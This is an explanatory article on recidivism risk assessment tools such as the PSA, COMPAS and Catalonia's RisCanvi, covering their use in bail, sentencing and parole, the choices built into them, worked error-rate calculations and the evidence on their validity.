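# Recidivism Prediction Tools and the Ethics of AI Assistance in Judicial Decisions

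## What recidivism scores are and where courts use them

A recidivism risk score is a number, or a category such as "high risk", that estimates a person's chance of a new arrest, conviction or imprisonment within a set period. Recidivism ordinarily means a return to crime, but no agency can observe that directly, so developers count one of these recorded events instead. Judges, parole boards, probation officers and prison staff consult these scores when they decide whom to release, how closely to supervise someone and where to house a prisoner.

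It is easy to mistake which event a recidivism score predicts. Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for bail hearings, as predicting new convictions. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, it predicts new arrests. These predictions differ because many arrests never lead to a conviction.

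Recidivism prediction tools are most common in the United States, where agencies in all 50 states and the District of Columbia use them (Stein, Pranschke and Pasternack, 2023, *Using Risk/Needs Assessments in Reentry Services*). England and Wales have their own national system, and so does Catalonia.

### The decisions at which a score appears

Courts first use these scores when deciding on pretrial release. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the person can go home to wait for trial and on what conditions, if any, such as cash bail or regular check-ins. The tools used at this stage usually estimate the chances of failure to appear (missing a required court date) and of a new arrest. The person is still legally innocent but may spend weeks or months in jail, and could lose a job or tenancy as a result. APPR cites the US Supreme Court's statement that detention before trial is "the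 carefully limited exception". Some tools don't recommend what the judge should do. The Public Safety Assessment, for example, produces only the estimates, and each local court system writes its own table, called a release conditions matrix, that matches scores to suggested conditions.

At sentencing, the judge typically sees the score in a pre-sentence report, a background study that a probation officer prepares. The score can affect whether a person goes to prison and for how long. Nebraska's use of these scores is well documented because its legislature ordered a study of every risk tool in the state's prisons, parole and probation. *Risk Assessments in Nebraska's Criminal Justice Agencies* (Welch, 2025) describes probation officers there using scores to inform court decisions and manage their own caseloads. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026), a review of 56 US studies,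 warns that small changes in perceived risk may lengthen a sentence, raise bail or lower the odds of parole.

Prisons then score people again. Nebraska's prison department uses the results to classify prisoners, assign housing and choose programmes. These decisions affect who a prisoner lives near and how freely they can move around. Scores can also affect the release date. In the US federal system, a tool called PATTERN, which the First Step Act of 2018 requires, helps determine whether a prisoner is eligible for a sentence reduction (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026, *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice*).

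Parole boards decide whether to release prisoners before their full sentences end, which can change their time in prison by years. Nebraska's board gets risk scores from the prison department and uses them as one of several aids in judging whether someone is ready for release. A 2024 Louisiana law goes much further, barring parole for prisoners whose score is not low.

Supervision is the last of these decisions and the least visible. For people on probation or parole, the score helps determine how often they must report and what treatment they must attend. Northpointe, the company that makes the COMPAS tool, suggests in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that a probation office run only the recidivism and violence scales on everyone, and give the full assessment to those who score as moderate or high risk. Closer supervision brings more rules, and breaking them can lead to prison,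 but it may also bring more help. Many of these tools are based on the principle that the people at highest risk should get the most intensive services, so a score that leads a judge to jail someone before trial might get the same person a place in treatment on probation.

Different tools can be used to score the same person at several of these decisions. Nebraska's probation office and its prisons use different instruments, and Welch examined, among other things, whether the state could use just one. A "high" rating on one instrument does not necessarily mean the same thing as a "high" rating on the other.

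### From interviews to points tables

Early in the twentieth century, parole decisions rested mostly on a short interview with the prisoner and the experience of the board members. The first serious alternative was a study by Ernest Burgess, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, which the Illinois parole board published in 1928. Burgess sorted 3,000 people paroled from three state prisons by 21 facts, including type of offence, number of associates and nationality. Each person got one point for every category they belonged to that had a parole violation rate below the overall average. Burgess then grouped people by their total points and found that the groups with more points had lower violation rates.

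Every points table since has kept something of this method, in which a scorer looks up recorded facts, turns them into points by a fixed rule drawn from past cases, adds the points, and compares the total with what happened to earlier people with similar totals. Such instruments are called actuarial tools, and their makers like to compare them to insurance. Illinois began using the method within a few years. Laune, in *A Technique for Developing Criteria of Parolability*, written in the 1930s, records that the state had hired sociologists to apply it to every male prisoner from the Illinois State Penitentiary who came before the board.

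According to the CSG Justice Center (2020), an American policy organisation, unaided professional judgement remained the usual way to assess risk until structured tools spread in the 1970s, and some agencies still rely on it despite evidence that it is not very accurate. The tools of that period, such as the Salient Factor Score for parole, relied mainly on facts that a person cannot change, like age and criminal record. Later tools added things that can change, such as employment, drug use and friends, because probation officers wanted to know what to work on as well as who was likely to reoffend. Atkinson and Casagrande cite research from the early 2000s that found between 75% and 97% of probation, parole and community corrections agencies used some tool.

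### The main tools

Five names recur in the research.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product that Northpointe, now called equivant, first developed in 1998. Its main scales predict new offences of any kind and new violent offences, and a separate scale covers pretrial release. Courts or corrections agencies in Wisconsin, California, New York and Broward County, Florida, have used it.

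The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is free, and its scoring rules are public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it using about 750,000 cases to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, be arrested again or be arrested for a violent offense before trial. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide. APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists about 150 more counties and cities, from Los Angeles County, with ten million people, to Harding County, New Mexico, with 657.

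Two Canadian psychologists, Don Andrews and James Bonta, developed the LSI-R (Level of Service Inventory-Revised) in the 1990s. It estimates the chance of reoffending from criminal history and personal circumstances, and is among the world's most widely used tools for sentencing and probation. Nebraska's probation office uses a successor, the LS/CMI.

The prison and probation service of England and Wales uses the Offender Assessment System (OASys), which it piloted between 1999 and 2001. Trained staff, often probation officers, use it to estimate how likely a person is to be reconvicted, judge the risk of serious harm to others, and plan the sentence.

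Catalonia's prison system uses a tool called RisCanvi. The regional justice department developed it with researchers at the University of Barcelona and introduced it in 2009 to estimate the risk of violent reoffending, self-harm, violence in prison and failure to return from leave.

### Mostly sums, rarely machine learning

News coverage tends to call all of these tools artificial intelligence, but whether that is right depends on how broadly the term is defined. Warren and colleagues deliberately include even simple rule-based scores, partly because people regarded the early ones as AI when they were new. The tools judges see are not like chatbots, and they don't keep learning from each new case.

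Most deployed tools compute a weighted sum. A pending charge adds a certain number of points, a previous missed court date adds others, and the total is the score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on risk scores and judges, concludes that most instruments in use around the world rest on older statistical methods of this sort. The PSA adds up points for nine factors. The owner of COMPAS publishes little about its formula, but outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest that it is also close to a weighted sum.

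In their search for working systems, they found exactly one that used machine learning in the stronger sense, where a computer searches through many possible formulas for the one that best fits past cases. Pennsylvania's parole board has used a random forest, a method that pools the predictions of many decision trees. Atkinson and Casagrande use a broader definition of machine learning that includes logistic regression, a standard statistical technique behind many points tables. Even so, they found no study reporting the use of deep learning, the family of methods behind today's language models, in courtroom risk scoring.

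This is partly because court files offer only a short list of facts about each person (age, record, pending charges, perhaps employment), while complex methods gain most from large amounts of data with complicated patterns, such as images or text. Simple models also suit courts somewhat better, because a defence lawyer can check a weighted sum by hand if the tool's owner discloses the weights, and complex models are harder to explain to a defendant.

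### Reading the errors: one example

Every tool makes mistakes, and much of the argument about these tools is over which mistakes to count and what to divide them by. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people, all of whom go free, and police rearrest 300 of them within two years. The base rate, the share of the group that has the predicted outcome, is 30%. The court chooses a cut-off and counts anyone who scores above it as high risk. Police rearrest 200 of the 400 people above the cut-off.

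| | Rearrested | Not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Labelled low risk | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Of the 700 people whom police did not rearrest, the tool had labelled 200 high risk, so the false positive rate is 200 ÷ 700, or 29%. Of the 300 whom police did rearrest, the tool had labelled 100 low risk, so the false negative rate is 100 ÷ 300, or 33%. Of the 400 people with the high-risk label, police rearrested 200, so the positive predictive value is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%.

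The 29% and the 50% both come from the same 200 people, who were labelled high risk and never rearrested. A vendor can truthfully report that the tool wrongly flags 29% of people who are not rearrested, and a defence lawyer can truthfully reply that the label is wrong for about half the people who receive it. The lawyer's figure is the one that applies when a judge is looking at a defendant marked "high risk", because the judge knows the label but not yet the outcome.

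Overall accuracy is a limited measure of how well a tool predicts rearrest. This tool is right about 700 people in 1,000. A rule that calls nobody high risk would be right just as often, even though it would miss all 300 rearrests. The problem gets worse as the outcome gets rarer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate.

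Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose the court raises it so that only 200 people count as high risk, and police rearrest 120 of them. The false positive rate falls to 80 ÷ 700, or 11%, and the positive predictive value rises to 60%. But 180 of the 300 people with a new arrest are now labelled low risk, a false negative rate of 60%. Which cut-off is better depends on how many people a court is willing to hold unnecessarily to prevent one more arrest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly treat this as a question of values, and the data can't settle it.

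### Three questions about the evidence

Figures like these measure how well a tool predicts, which is only the first of three questions that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use to sort the research. The second is whether the tool predicts better than an unaided judge. A judge may notice things that no database records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but may also be swayed by tiredness or a defendant's manner. Comparing tools with judges is difficult because nobody can see what a person held in jail would have done if released.

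The third question is whether a judge decides better with the score than without it. It matters most to a court considering a tool, since judges make the final decision in nearly every system. It is also the hardest to answer, because judges weigh deterrence and punishment as well as risk, so a decision that departs from the score is not necessarily a mistake. Even a tool that predicts better than judges could change nothing if they routinely disregard it.

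## Choosing the outcome, the records and the cut-offs

Developers of a risk score must choose which event to predict, whose records to learn from, which facts to use and how much weight to give each, and where to set the cut-off between low and high risk. A bad choice can be hard to detect because developers usually test a tool on the same kind of records they built it from.

### What counts as reoffending

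Arrests are the most plentiful recorded proxy for reoffending and the quickest to appear, but an arrest counts even if nobody proves that the person committed a crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), in *How the PSA Works*, defines a new criminal arrest to include a citation or a summons, so a defendant can be counted as rearrested without ever going into custody. A conviction means that a court has tested the evidence or the defendant has admitted guilt, but it can take a year or more and may never happen if a witness withdraws. Imprisonment comes last, and it depends on the sentencing judge as well as on the crime.

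Catalonia's RisCanvi counts people as recidivists if, within five years of release, they get a new prison sentence and enter prison to serve it. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, explain that courts there can be so slow that someone serves a sentence, goes home, and then returns to prison for a crime committed before the first term. A simple count of returns would wrongly count this as recidivism. Officials have had to sort out such cases by hand, and they do it too rarely to keep the tool's data up to date.

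Failure to appear has a similar weakness. Under APPR's definition, a missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or a similar action, so a lenient judge lowers the measured rate even if just as many people miss their hearings.

Arrest data also reflect where police look. Suppose 1,000 people return to each of two neighbourhoods and 300 in each commit another offence. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and arrest half of the offenders there, but only a quarter in the second. The recorded rearrest rate would be 15% in the first and 7.5% in the second. A tool built on these records would rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky. It would also look well calibrated, because the developer would check its predictions against the same arrests.

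Leaving addresses out of the tool doesn't remove the effect of uneven policing, since earlier arrests and pending charges also reflect it. The effect can even grow over time, because people with high scores get closer supervision. This leads to more recorded violations and arrests, which become the data for the next version. Singh and Castillo give this feedback as one reason to avoid using arrests as the outcome. Convictions are better in that courts have thrown out some of the weak cases, but they can't fully correct for uneven policing, because courts can only convict people the police have caught.

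### Risk if nobody intervenes

A pretrial score estimates how likely the outcome is if the judge releases the defendant without bail. As *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out, the score does not measure whether bail or detention would help. Courts still tend to treat a high score as a reason to impose one or the other. The paper sorts defendants into four types by what would happen under release and under cash bail, which defendants must pay to go free. The table applies these types to two invented groups of 100 people.

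| Type | Rearrested if released? | Rearrested if given cash bail? | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 68 | 60 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 25 | 5 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 2 | 10 |
| "Hopeless" (rearrested either way) | Yes | Yes | 5 | 25 |

In both groups, police would rearrest 30 of 100 people after release, so an accurate risk score averages 30% in each. Cash bail for everyone would cut rearrests in group A from 30 to 7 but raise them in group B from 30 to 35, perhaps because people who can't pay lose their jobs while in jail. A court that used only the risk score would treat the two groups alike.

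Nobody can see which type a particular defendant belongs to. If a judge sets bail and no arrest follows, the defendant may have been preventable, or may have been safe and suffered for nothing. Imai and colleagues address this by assigning one value to what happened and another to what would have happened under the other decision, then adding the two. The court can, for instance, count bail for a safe person as a worse result than bail for a preventable one. With this kind of sum, researchers don't need to know how many people belong to each type. They need only the rearrest rates under release and under bail, which are 30% and 7% in group A. The paper offers a way to judge decisions but doesn't provide a triage score ready for use in court.

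The same gap affects prisons. Singh and Castillo argue that RisCanvi should not be used to guide rehabilitation, because it predicts who will return to prison but not which programme would prevent that.

### The people missing from the records

A developer has to build the tool from records of people who were released, and judges did not choose those people at random. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 200 defendants have files that look identical. The judge releases 100 of them, mostly those with a relative in court to vouch for them, and police rearrest 20. The other 100 stay in jail. The data show a 20% risk for people with this file, but if 40 of those in jail would also have been rearrested had they been released, the true figure is 30%. The tool will then understate the risk for the people the judge kept in jail. If the judge was poor at assessing risk, the tool could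 overstate it for them instead, and the developer can't tell which from the files alone.

Researchers have partial remedies for this gap. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would have held, and those people's later records fill part of it. Researchers can also collect everything the judge saw. In a trial in four Utah counties, judges made the first decision from papers alone: the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal history they looked up and, in some cases, the risk score. Imai and colleagues obtained the same papers, so they could compare defendants who looked alike to the judge but got different decisions, and assume that the decisions differed for reasons unrelated to risk. That assumption is much less plausible in a court that holds a live hearing, where the judge also sees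 the defendant and hears from lawyers.

Tools for prisoners near the end of their sentences suffer less from this problem, since nearly all of those people get out.

### Mistakes in the file and in the dataset

Even a well-designed tool fails if someone enters the wrong record. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) describes a California defendant with a long criminal history who went free before trial after someone entered a much shorter history into the scoring system, and who then murdered a bystander. Mistakes can also keep people in prison. According to *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on that paper, a parole board turned down a Mr Rodríguez after an error in his COMPAS assessment.

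Longer forms give more room for error. The COMPAS questionnaire has up to 137 items. With a 1% error rate and independent errors, about 75% of people answering all 137 would have at least one wrong entry, and about 40% would have two or more. The same error rate on a nine-item form would affect only about 9% of people. Rudin and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that a 1% error rate could put several wrong entries on almost everyone's COMPAS questionnaire.

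In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For each magistrate, they generated every simple rule that matched the decisions about as well as the best one. Between 2% and 33% of decisions, depending on the magistrate, fit none of these rules. The team read the hearing records for a sample of those decisions, and every one involved a data-entry or form error, charges from outside the county, or details missing from the database. A risk score that used the same database would miss the same information.

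Researchers make mistakes with records too. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica alleged that COMPAS was racially biased and published the data behind their analysis, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. It covered people whom Broward County, Florida, had screened in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica followed their records to 1 April 2016, so anyone screened after 1 April 2014 had not had two full years to reoffend. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's two-year file included people screened after that date only if they had a new arrest.

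The mistake left 998 extra recidivists in a file of 7,214 people, 40% more recidivists than there should have been. The two-year recidivism rate in the file was 45.1%, and it fell to 36.2% when Barenstein applied the same date limit to everyone.

This error affects some statistics far more than others. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, police rearrested 300, and the tool had labelled 200 of those high risk. Adding 40% more recidivists with the same mix of labels gives 420 rearrests, 280 of them among people labelled high risk. The false positive rate stays at 200 ÷ 700, or 29%, because it is calculated only from people who were not rearrested, and the false negative rate stays at 33%. But the positive predictive value rises from 50% to 280 ÷ 480, or 58%, so the high-risk label looks more trustworthy than it is. Barenstein found the same pattern in the real data, where the error barely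 changed the false positive and false negative rates but inflated the base rate and the positive predictive value.

### Scoring a defendant with the PSA

The PSA's weights are public, so anyone can calculate the scores for a case. Its developers weighted each factor by how strongly it was associated with each outcome in past cases. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* notes that earlier pretrial tools combined new crime and missed court dates into a single score. The PSA scores them separately and adds a flag for violence.

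In this invented example, police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He already has a charge pending in another case and one previous conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and he missed one court date last year. The points come from APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020). A dash means the factor does not count towards that score.

| Factor | His record | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
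|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offence (with an extra point if aged 20 or under) | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Previous misdemeanour conviction | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Previous felony conviction | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Previous violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date in past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Older missed court date | No | 0 | – | – |
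| Previous sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| Total points | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Reported result | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

For failure to appear and new violent arrest, the tool gives one point to anyone with a previous conviction, regardless of how many convictions they have or whether those were misdemeanours or felonies.

A pending charge, which no court has yet tested, adds three points to the total for a new arrest, more than any other item and three times as much as a previous felony conviction. This weighting may well be right as a prediction, because people with an open case may be in an unsettled period of their lives. But uneven policing also affects the score most easily through this item. A defendant with seven points, three of them for a pending charge, would have had four if the prosecutor had dropped the other case the week before, and his score would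 have been 3 instead of 5.

Small differences in age also matter. At 23 he would have five points and a score of 4. If the current charge were violent, his violence total would rise from 2 to 4, just enough to raise the flag.

APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) bans scoring by hand to avoid arithmetic errors, though automated scoring does not correct errors in the records. The document also requires each report to show the result for all nine factors, so a defence lawyer can see that the report lists a pending charge and check whether it is still pending.

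### Fixed facts and changeable ones

Our defendant's PSA scores can fall as he turns 23, his other case ends and his missed court date becomes more than two years old. Nothing he does on a treatment programme would lower them, nor would finding work or stopping drinking, because the tool doesn't use that information. This is a reasonable trade-off for a decision made within a day or two of arrest, because clerks can check court records quickly and don't have to rely on an interview.

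It makes less sense for a prisoner serving six years. RisCanvi combines 20 fixed facts, such as age at the start of criminal activity, with 23 that can change, such as level of education. In principle, prisoners who make progress should see their risk fall, but the formula now in use doesn't guarantee it. Staff should repeat the assessment every six months, but Singh and Castillo found longer gaps for most prisoners. Complete assessments are reliably available only near the end of a prison sentence.

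Changeable facts about a person raise a separate fairness problem, because many of them are also signs of poverty. The COMPAS questionnaire asks people how hard it is for them to find a job above the minimum wage. Answering that it is hard may predict rearrest, but it may also reflect a lack of jobs where the person lives.

### What outsiders could reconstruct of COMPAS

COMPAS can't be worked through in the same way. The company's guide for practitioners gives an equation for the violence score, but not the weights by which each item is multiplied. Being older and having a later first arrest lower the score, while a history of violence, problems with education and work, and failure to comply with earlier supervision raise it.

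Rudin, Wang and Coker tried to work out the formula from the ProPublica data and additional court records, starting with age. At each age, the lowest score in the data should belong to someone who had never been arrested before and whose score depends only on age. If the published equation were accurate, these lowest scores would form a straight line when plotted against age.

They formed a curve. The team estimated that the violence score falls by 0.205 a year until about age 22, then by 0.070 a year until the mid-thirties, and more slowly after that. A year of age therefore lowers the score about three times as much at 20 as at 25. After the team subtracted the effect of age, criminal history explained surprisingly little of what was left. The team also found people with serious records and very low scores. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, but the lowest possible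 score for violence. The team could not tell whether this was a data error or how the tool is meant to work.

Equivant first argues that critics misdescribe the tool. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a 2018 reply to a different study, the company objected to the figure of 137 inputs. It said that the risk assessment has only six and that most of the questionnaire assesses needs, such as treatment. Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questionnaire items behind the violence score. The counts of six and 26 may be compatible, because the formula first combines many of the answers into a few subscales.

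Two employees, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replied to the reconstruction itself. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote their reply at length in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*. Jackson and Mendoza called the equation "a clearly informal description" for practitioners and said that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. They said that every agency using the tool already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring process. They also said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges.

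This reply nearly concedes the point about age, since transforming the variable would turn the straight line into a curve. The objection about arrests is stronger. When the researchers reran the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer link to criminal history. They also lacked the answers on education, work and drug use. Their claim that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history is therefore shaky, but the finding on age looks solid. An agency's right to see the formula doesn't help the person it scores, and the legal complaint about secrecy starts with that person's lack of access.

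### From points to a recommendation

Our invented defendant has a 4 for failure to appear and a 5 for new arrest. Whether he should be released is a separate question, and answering it from his points requires two sets of cut-offs.

The developer chooses the first set of cut-offs. The PSA's makers chose to convert seven or eight points on the new-arrest scale to a score of 5, and nine to thirteen points to a 6. COMPAS scores people from 1 to 10 by comparing their raw results with a local population, so the same answers could produce a 7 in one county and a 5 in another. A "high" COMPAS score therefore means high compared with that population, which doesn't necessarily mean a high chance of rearrest.

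Local officials draw the second set, in the release conditions matrix. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, describe New Jersey's version, a grid with one PSA score along each side. Each box holds a recommendation, ranging from release on a promise to return, through several levels of monitoring, to home detention or electronic tagging and stricter options. Courts, prosecutors and public defenders typically agree on the recommendations, taking account of state law and how many people the pretrial service can supervise. Some charges override the grid, such as murder, for which the recommendation is to hold the defendant whatever the scores.

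Officials can calculate a cut-off from how harmful they consider each outcome. Suppose they consider a new arrest five times as bad as holding someone until trial. If detention prevents the arrest, holding a person is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 20%. If they consider an arrest only twice as bad, the cut-off is 50%. Thousands of people may fall between those two cut-offs. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran a calculation of this kind on early data from 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. They concluded that the PSA-based recommendations may be harsher than necessary unless the county considers missed court dates and new crimes harmful enough.

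In *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, a law article about sentencing tools, Eaglin objects that developers make such choices without any law to guide them, even though the choices involve views about equality and the purpose of punishment. A county can at least debate its local grid in public. The developer's cut-offs attract less attention, and officials may mistake them for technical details.

### Rebuilding Catalonia's tool

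Singh and Castillo's study of RisCanvi shows how much these choices can matter. An outside audit in 2024 had already found that the tool missed many recidivists and wrongly flagged foreigners and Spanish nationals at significantly different rates.

To label the outcome, they first worked with sentencing researchers at the Catalan justice department to write a program that applies the legal rules on who counts as a recidivist. The department's researchers checked random samples and explained each mistake, and the authors revised the program until its labels matched the department's. It then reproduced the official labels for all releases between 2010 and 2015. This gave them 17,542 labelled releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as were used to train the current RisCanvi.

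They used a method called SLIM to build simple points tables with whole-number weights from these data. They allowed no negative weights, so an improvement in any changeable factor can never raise a prisoner's score. For comparison, they trained CatBoost, a more complex machine-learning method that the 2024 audit had recommended. They tested everything on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019, of whom 29% returned within five years. The table also includes their proposed lowest-risk policy, which combines several simple models. The head counts are approximate.

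| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | SLIM | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivists missed | 84.3% (460) | 12.1% (66) | 17.0% (93) | 31.1% (170) |
| Non-recidivists flagged | 5.2% (70) | 46.6% (620) | 43.0% (570) | 27.8% (370) |
| Overall accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Balanced accuracy | 55.3% | 70.7% | 70.0% | 70.6% |

RisCanvi has the highest overall accuracy, but that means little here because predicting that nobody would return would have scored about 71%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of recidivists and the share of non-recidivists that a tool gets right, so random guessing scores 50%. RisCanvi does only slightly better than that. The simple tables do as well as CatBoost on this measure, so there is little reason to replace an old formula with one that nobody can read.

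SLIM correctly flags about 370 more recidivists than RisCanvi, but it also wrongly flags about 500 more people. Some of the difference may be due to where each tool's cut-off is set.

The training data also have a flaw, similar to the one in ProPublica's file. They include 1,958 recidivists released between 2015 and 2018 but no non-recidivists from those years, because at the start of 2019 nobody could know who would stay out for five years. This probably pushes the new models towards predicting a return to prison. Singh and Castillo say that any agency building a tool would face the same gap, and that leaving those years out made the models less accurate. The test year is complete, so the error rates in the table don't have this problem.

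### Seventy-eight models, one prisoner

Many points tables were about equally accurate. The researchers took those whose error rates on the training data were within one percentage point of the best, then searched for the ones whose error rates differed least between groups defined by age, sex and nationality. This left 78 tables. Their weights varied a great deal, so a prisoner might be high risk under the table that the department happened to pick and low risk under another that is about as accurate.

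Two of the 78 models, picked at random, gave the same label in 91% of cases on average. With only two labels, two models disagree about a person exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so they disagree most when their mistakes fall on different people. A set of 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people could agree as little as 54% of the time, according to Singh and Castillo's worst-case formula. The actual models agreed much more because they mostly made mistakes about the same people.

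Even so, the 91% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because all 78 models agreed on only nearly 70% of the prisoners. The labels of the rest, more than 560 people in a single year, depended on the choice of model. Most of them were close to the cut-off. Earlier studies, including some that used COMPAS data, often found much more disagreement. The researchers suggest that their extra requirements on progress and equal error rates may have kept the models similar.

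Singh and Castillo propose settling doubtful cases in the prisoner's favour. The system would run all the models and give each person the lowest risk score any of them produces, so one low-risk result is enough to avoid the high-risk label. They base this on the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. They also argue on practical grounds that prisoners can't see the formula or find out that an equally good one would have cleared them, so the policy works like an appeal they win automatically.

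It also reduced the largest gap in false positive rates between any two groups to half a percentage point, compared with 7.5 points for RisCanvi. It had higher balanced accuracy than averaging the models, picking one at random, or taking the highest risk. Part of its success may come from offsetting the surplus of recidivists in the training data, since the paper lists the missing non-recidivists as one reason it works.

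Compared with a single SLIM table, the lowest-risk policy spares about 200 people a wrong high-risk label, but it misses about 77 more people who will go back to prison, roughly one for every 2.6 spared. Many people would accept that trade if the label means refusing parole, but there is less reason to be so cautious about giving the label if it only leads to more help. The policy is easier to defend on public safety grounds when compared with RisCanvi, the tool Catalonia uses now, because it misses about 170 recidivists while RisCanvi misses 460. But these figures come from a calculation on past records, and nobody has yet tested what prison staff and judges would do with the new scores.

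## Testing how accurate a score is, and whether it beats a judge

To validate a risk score, researchers wait for a set period after people are scored, then compare the scores with what happened. They often summarize the result in a single figure, which can easily mislead.

It helps to check first whom a study followed, for how long and for which outcome. Slobogin (2026), in *Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk*, notes that many tools estimate risk over several years, although pretrial detention and many sentences are much shorter. Some tools also count simple assaults as violent crimes. A judge who wants to know whether a defendant will seriously hurt someone in the two months before trial may learn little from a tool's good result on either kind of test.

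### When the outcome is rare

The tool in the earlier example of 1,000 people was right 70% of the time, the same as a rule that predicts that nobody will be rearrested. The tool is still more useful, because police rearrested half of the people it labelled high risk and only a sixth of those it labelled low risk.

Now suppose the court wants to predict violent offences, and police arrest only 50 of the 1,000 people for one. The tool still wrongly flags 29% of the people who are not arrested for a violent offence and misses 33% of those who are.

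| | Violent arrest | No violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 33 | 271 | 304 |
| Labelled low risk | 17 | 679 | 696 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is now 33 ÷ 304, or about 11%, down from 50%. The tool distinguishes between the two groups as well as before, but it could now wrongly flag 950 people and correctly flag only 50. Using the stricter cut-off from the earlier example raises the positive predictive value to only about 16%, and the tool then misses 30 of the 50 arrests for violent crimes.

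The low-risk label is much more dependable, since only 17 of the 696 people who received it, or 2.4%, are arrested for violence. A court could reasonably use this tool to decide whom to release without further inquiry. If the court used it to decide whom to detain, it would hold about eight people who would not have been arrested for violence for each one who would.

Real tools have the same difficulty. Slobogin puts the rate of violent reoffending at only 5% to 20%, depending on the group. MIT's *The Problem with Risk Assessment Tools* (2017), an opinion article, objects that the PSA flags people for violence without telling judges how likely violence is, so judges may overestimate the danger and detain far more people than they should. Courts could fix much of this by printing the observed rate of violent arrests next to the flag.

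### What the AUC measures

Most validation studies report the AUC instead of overall accuracy, because accuracy depends heavily on the base rate. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In the original example, pairing each of the 300 people whom police rearrested with each of the 700 they did not gives 210,000 pairs. In 100,000 of these pairs, the tool labelled the rearrested person high risk and the other person low risk. In 20,000 it did the reverse, and in the other 90,000 it gave both people the same label. If each tie counts as half a success, the AUC is (100,000 + 45,000) ÷ 210,000, or 0.69. A tool with ten levels produces fewer ties, but the calculation is the same.

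An AUC of 0.69 does not mean that the tool is right about 69% of people, and a judge can't use it to work out how far to trust a high-risk label. In the violent-offence example, the AUC is also 0.69 but the label is right only 11% of the time, because the AUC does not change with the base rate as long as the two error rates stay the same. This makes it useful for comparing studies from places with different crime rates. But the AUC of a many-level score also does not depend on where officials set the cut-off, so it can't be used to detect a problem like that of Catalonia's RisCanvi, which missed 84% of recidivists at the cut-off in use.

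### What the reviews found

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, reviewed studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, which they called acceptable accuracy.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also summarise a 2022 review of sentencing tools. The AUCs in the review ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. Among studies of more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Chance produces more extreme results in small samples. The review found that small studies, and studies co-written by a tool's developers, typically made tools look better than they were. A court that receives a vendor's validation report should therefore check how many people were studied and whether the tool's developers helped write it before looking at the AUC.

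Accuracy varies somewhat with the type of offence. An older analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found an average AUC of 0.66 for offending in general, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offences. The choice of tool seems to matter less. *The efficacy of violence prediction*, which combined 28 reports on nine tools, found them essentially interchangeable for predicting violence. It also concluded that they were too inaccurate to be the sole basis for decisions such as preventive detention.

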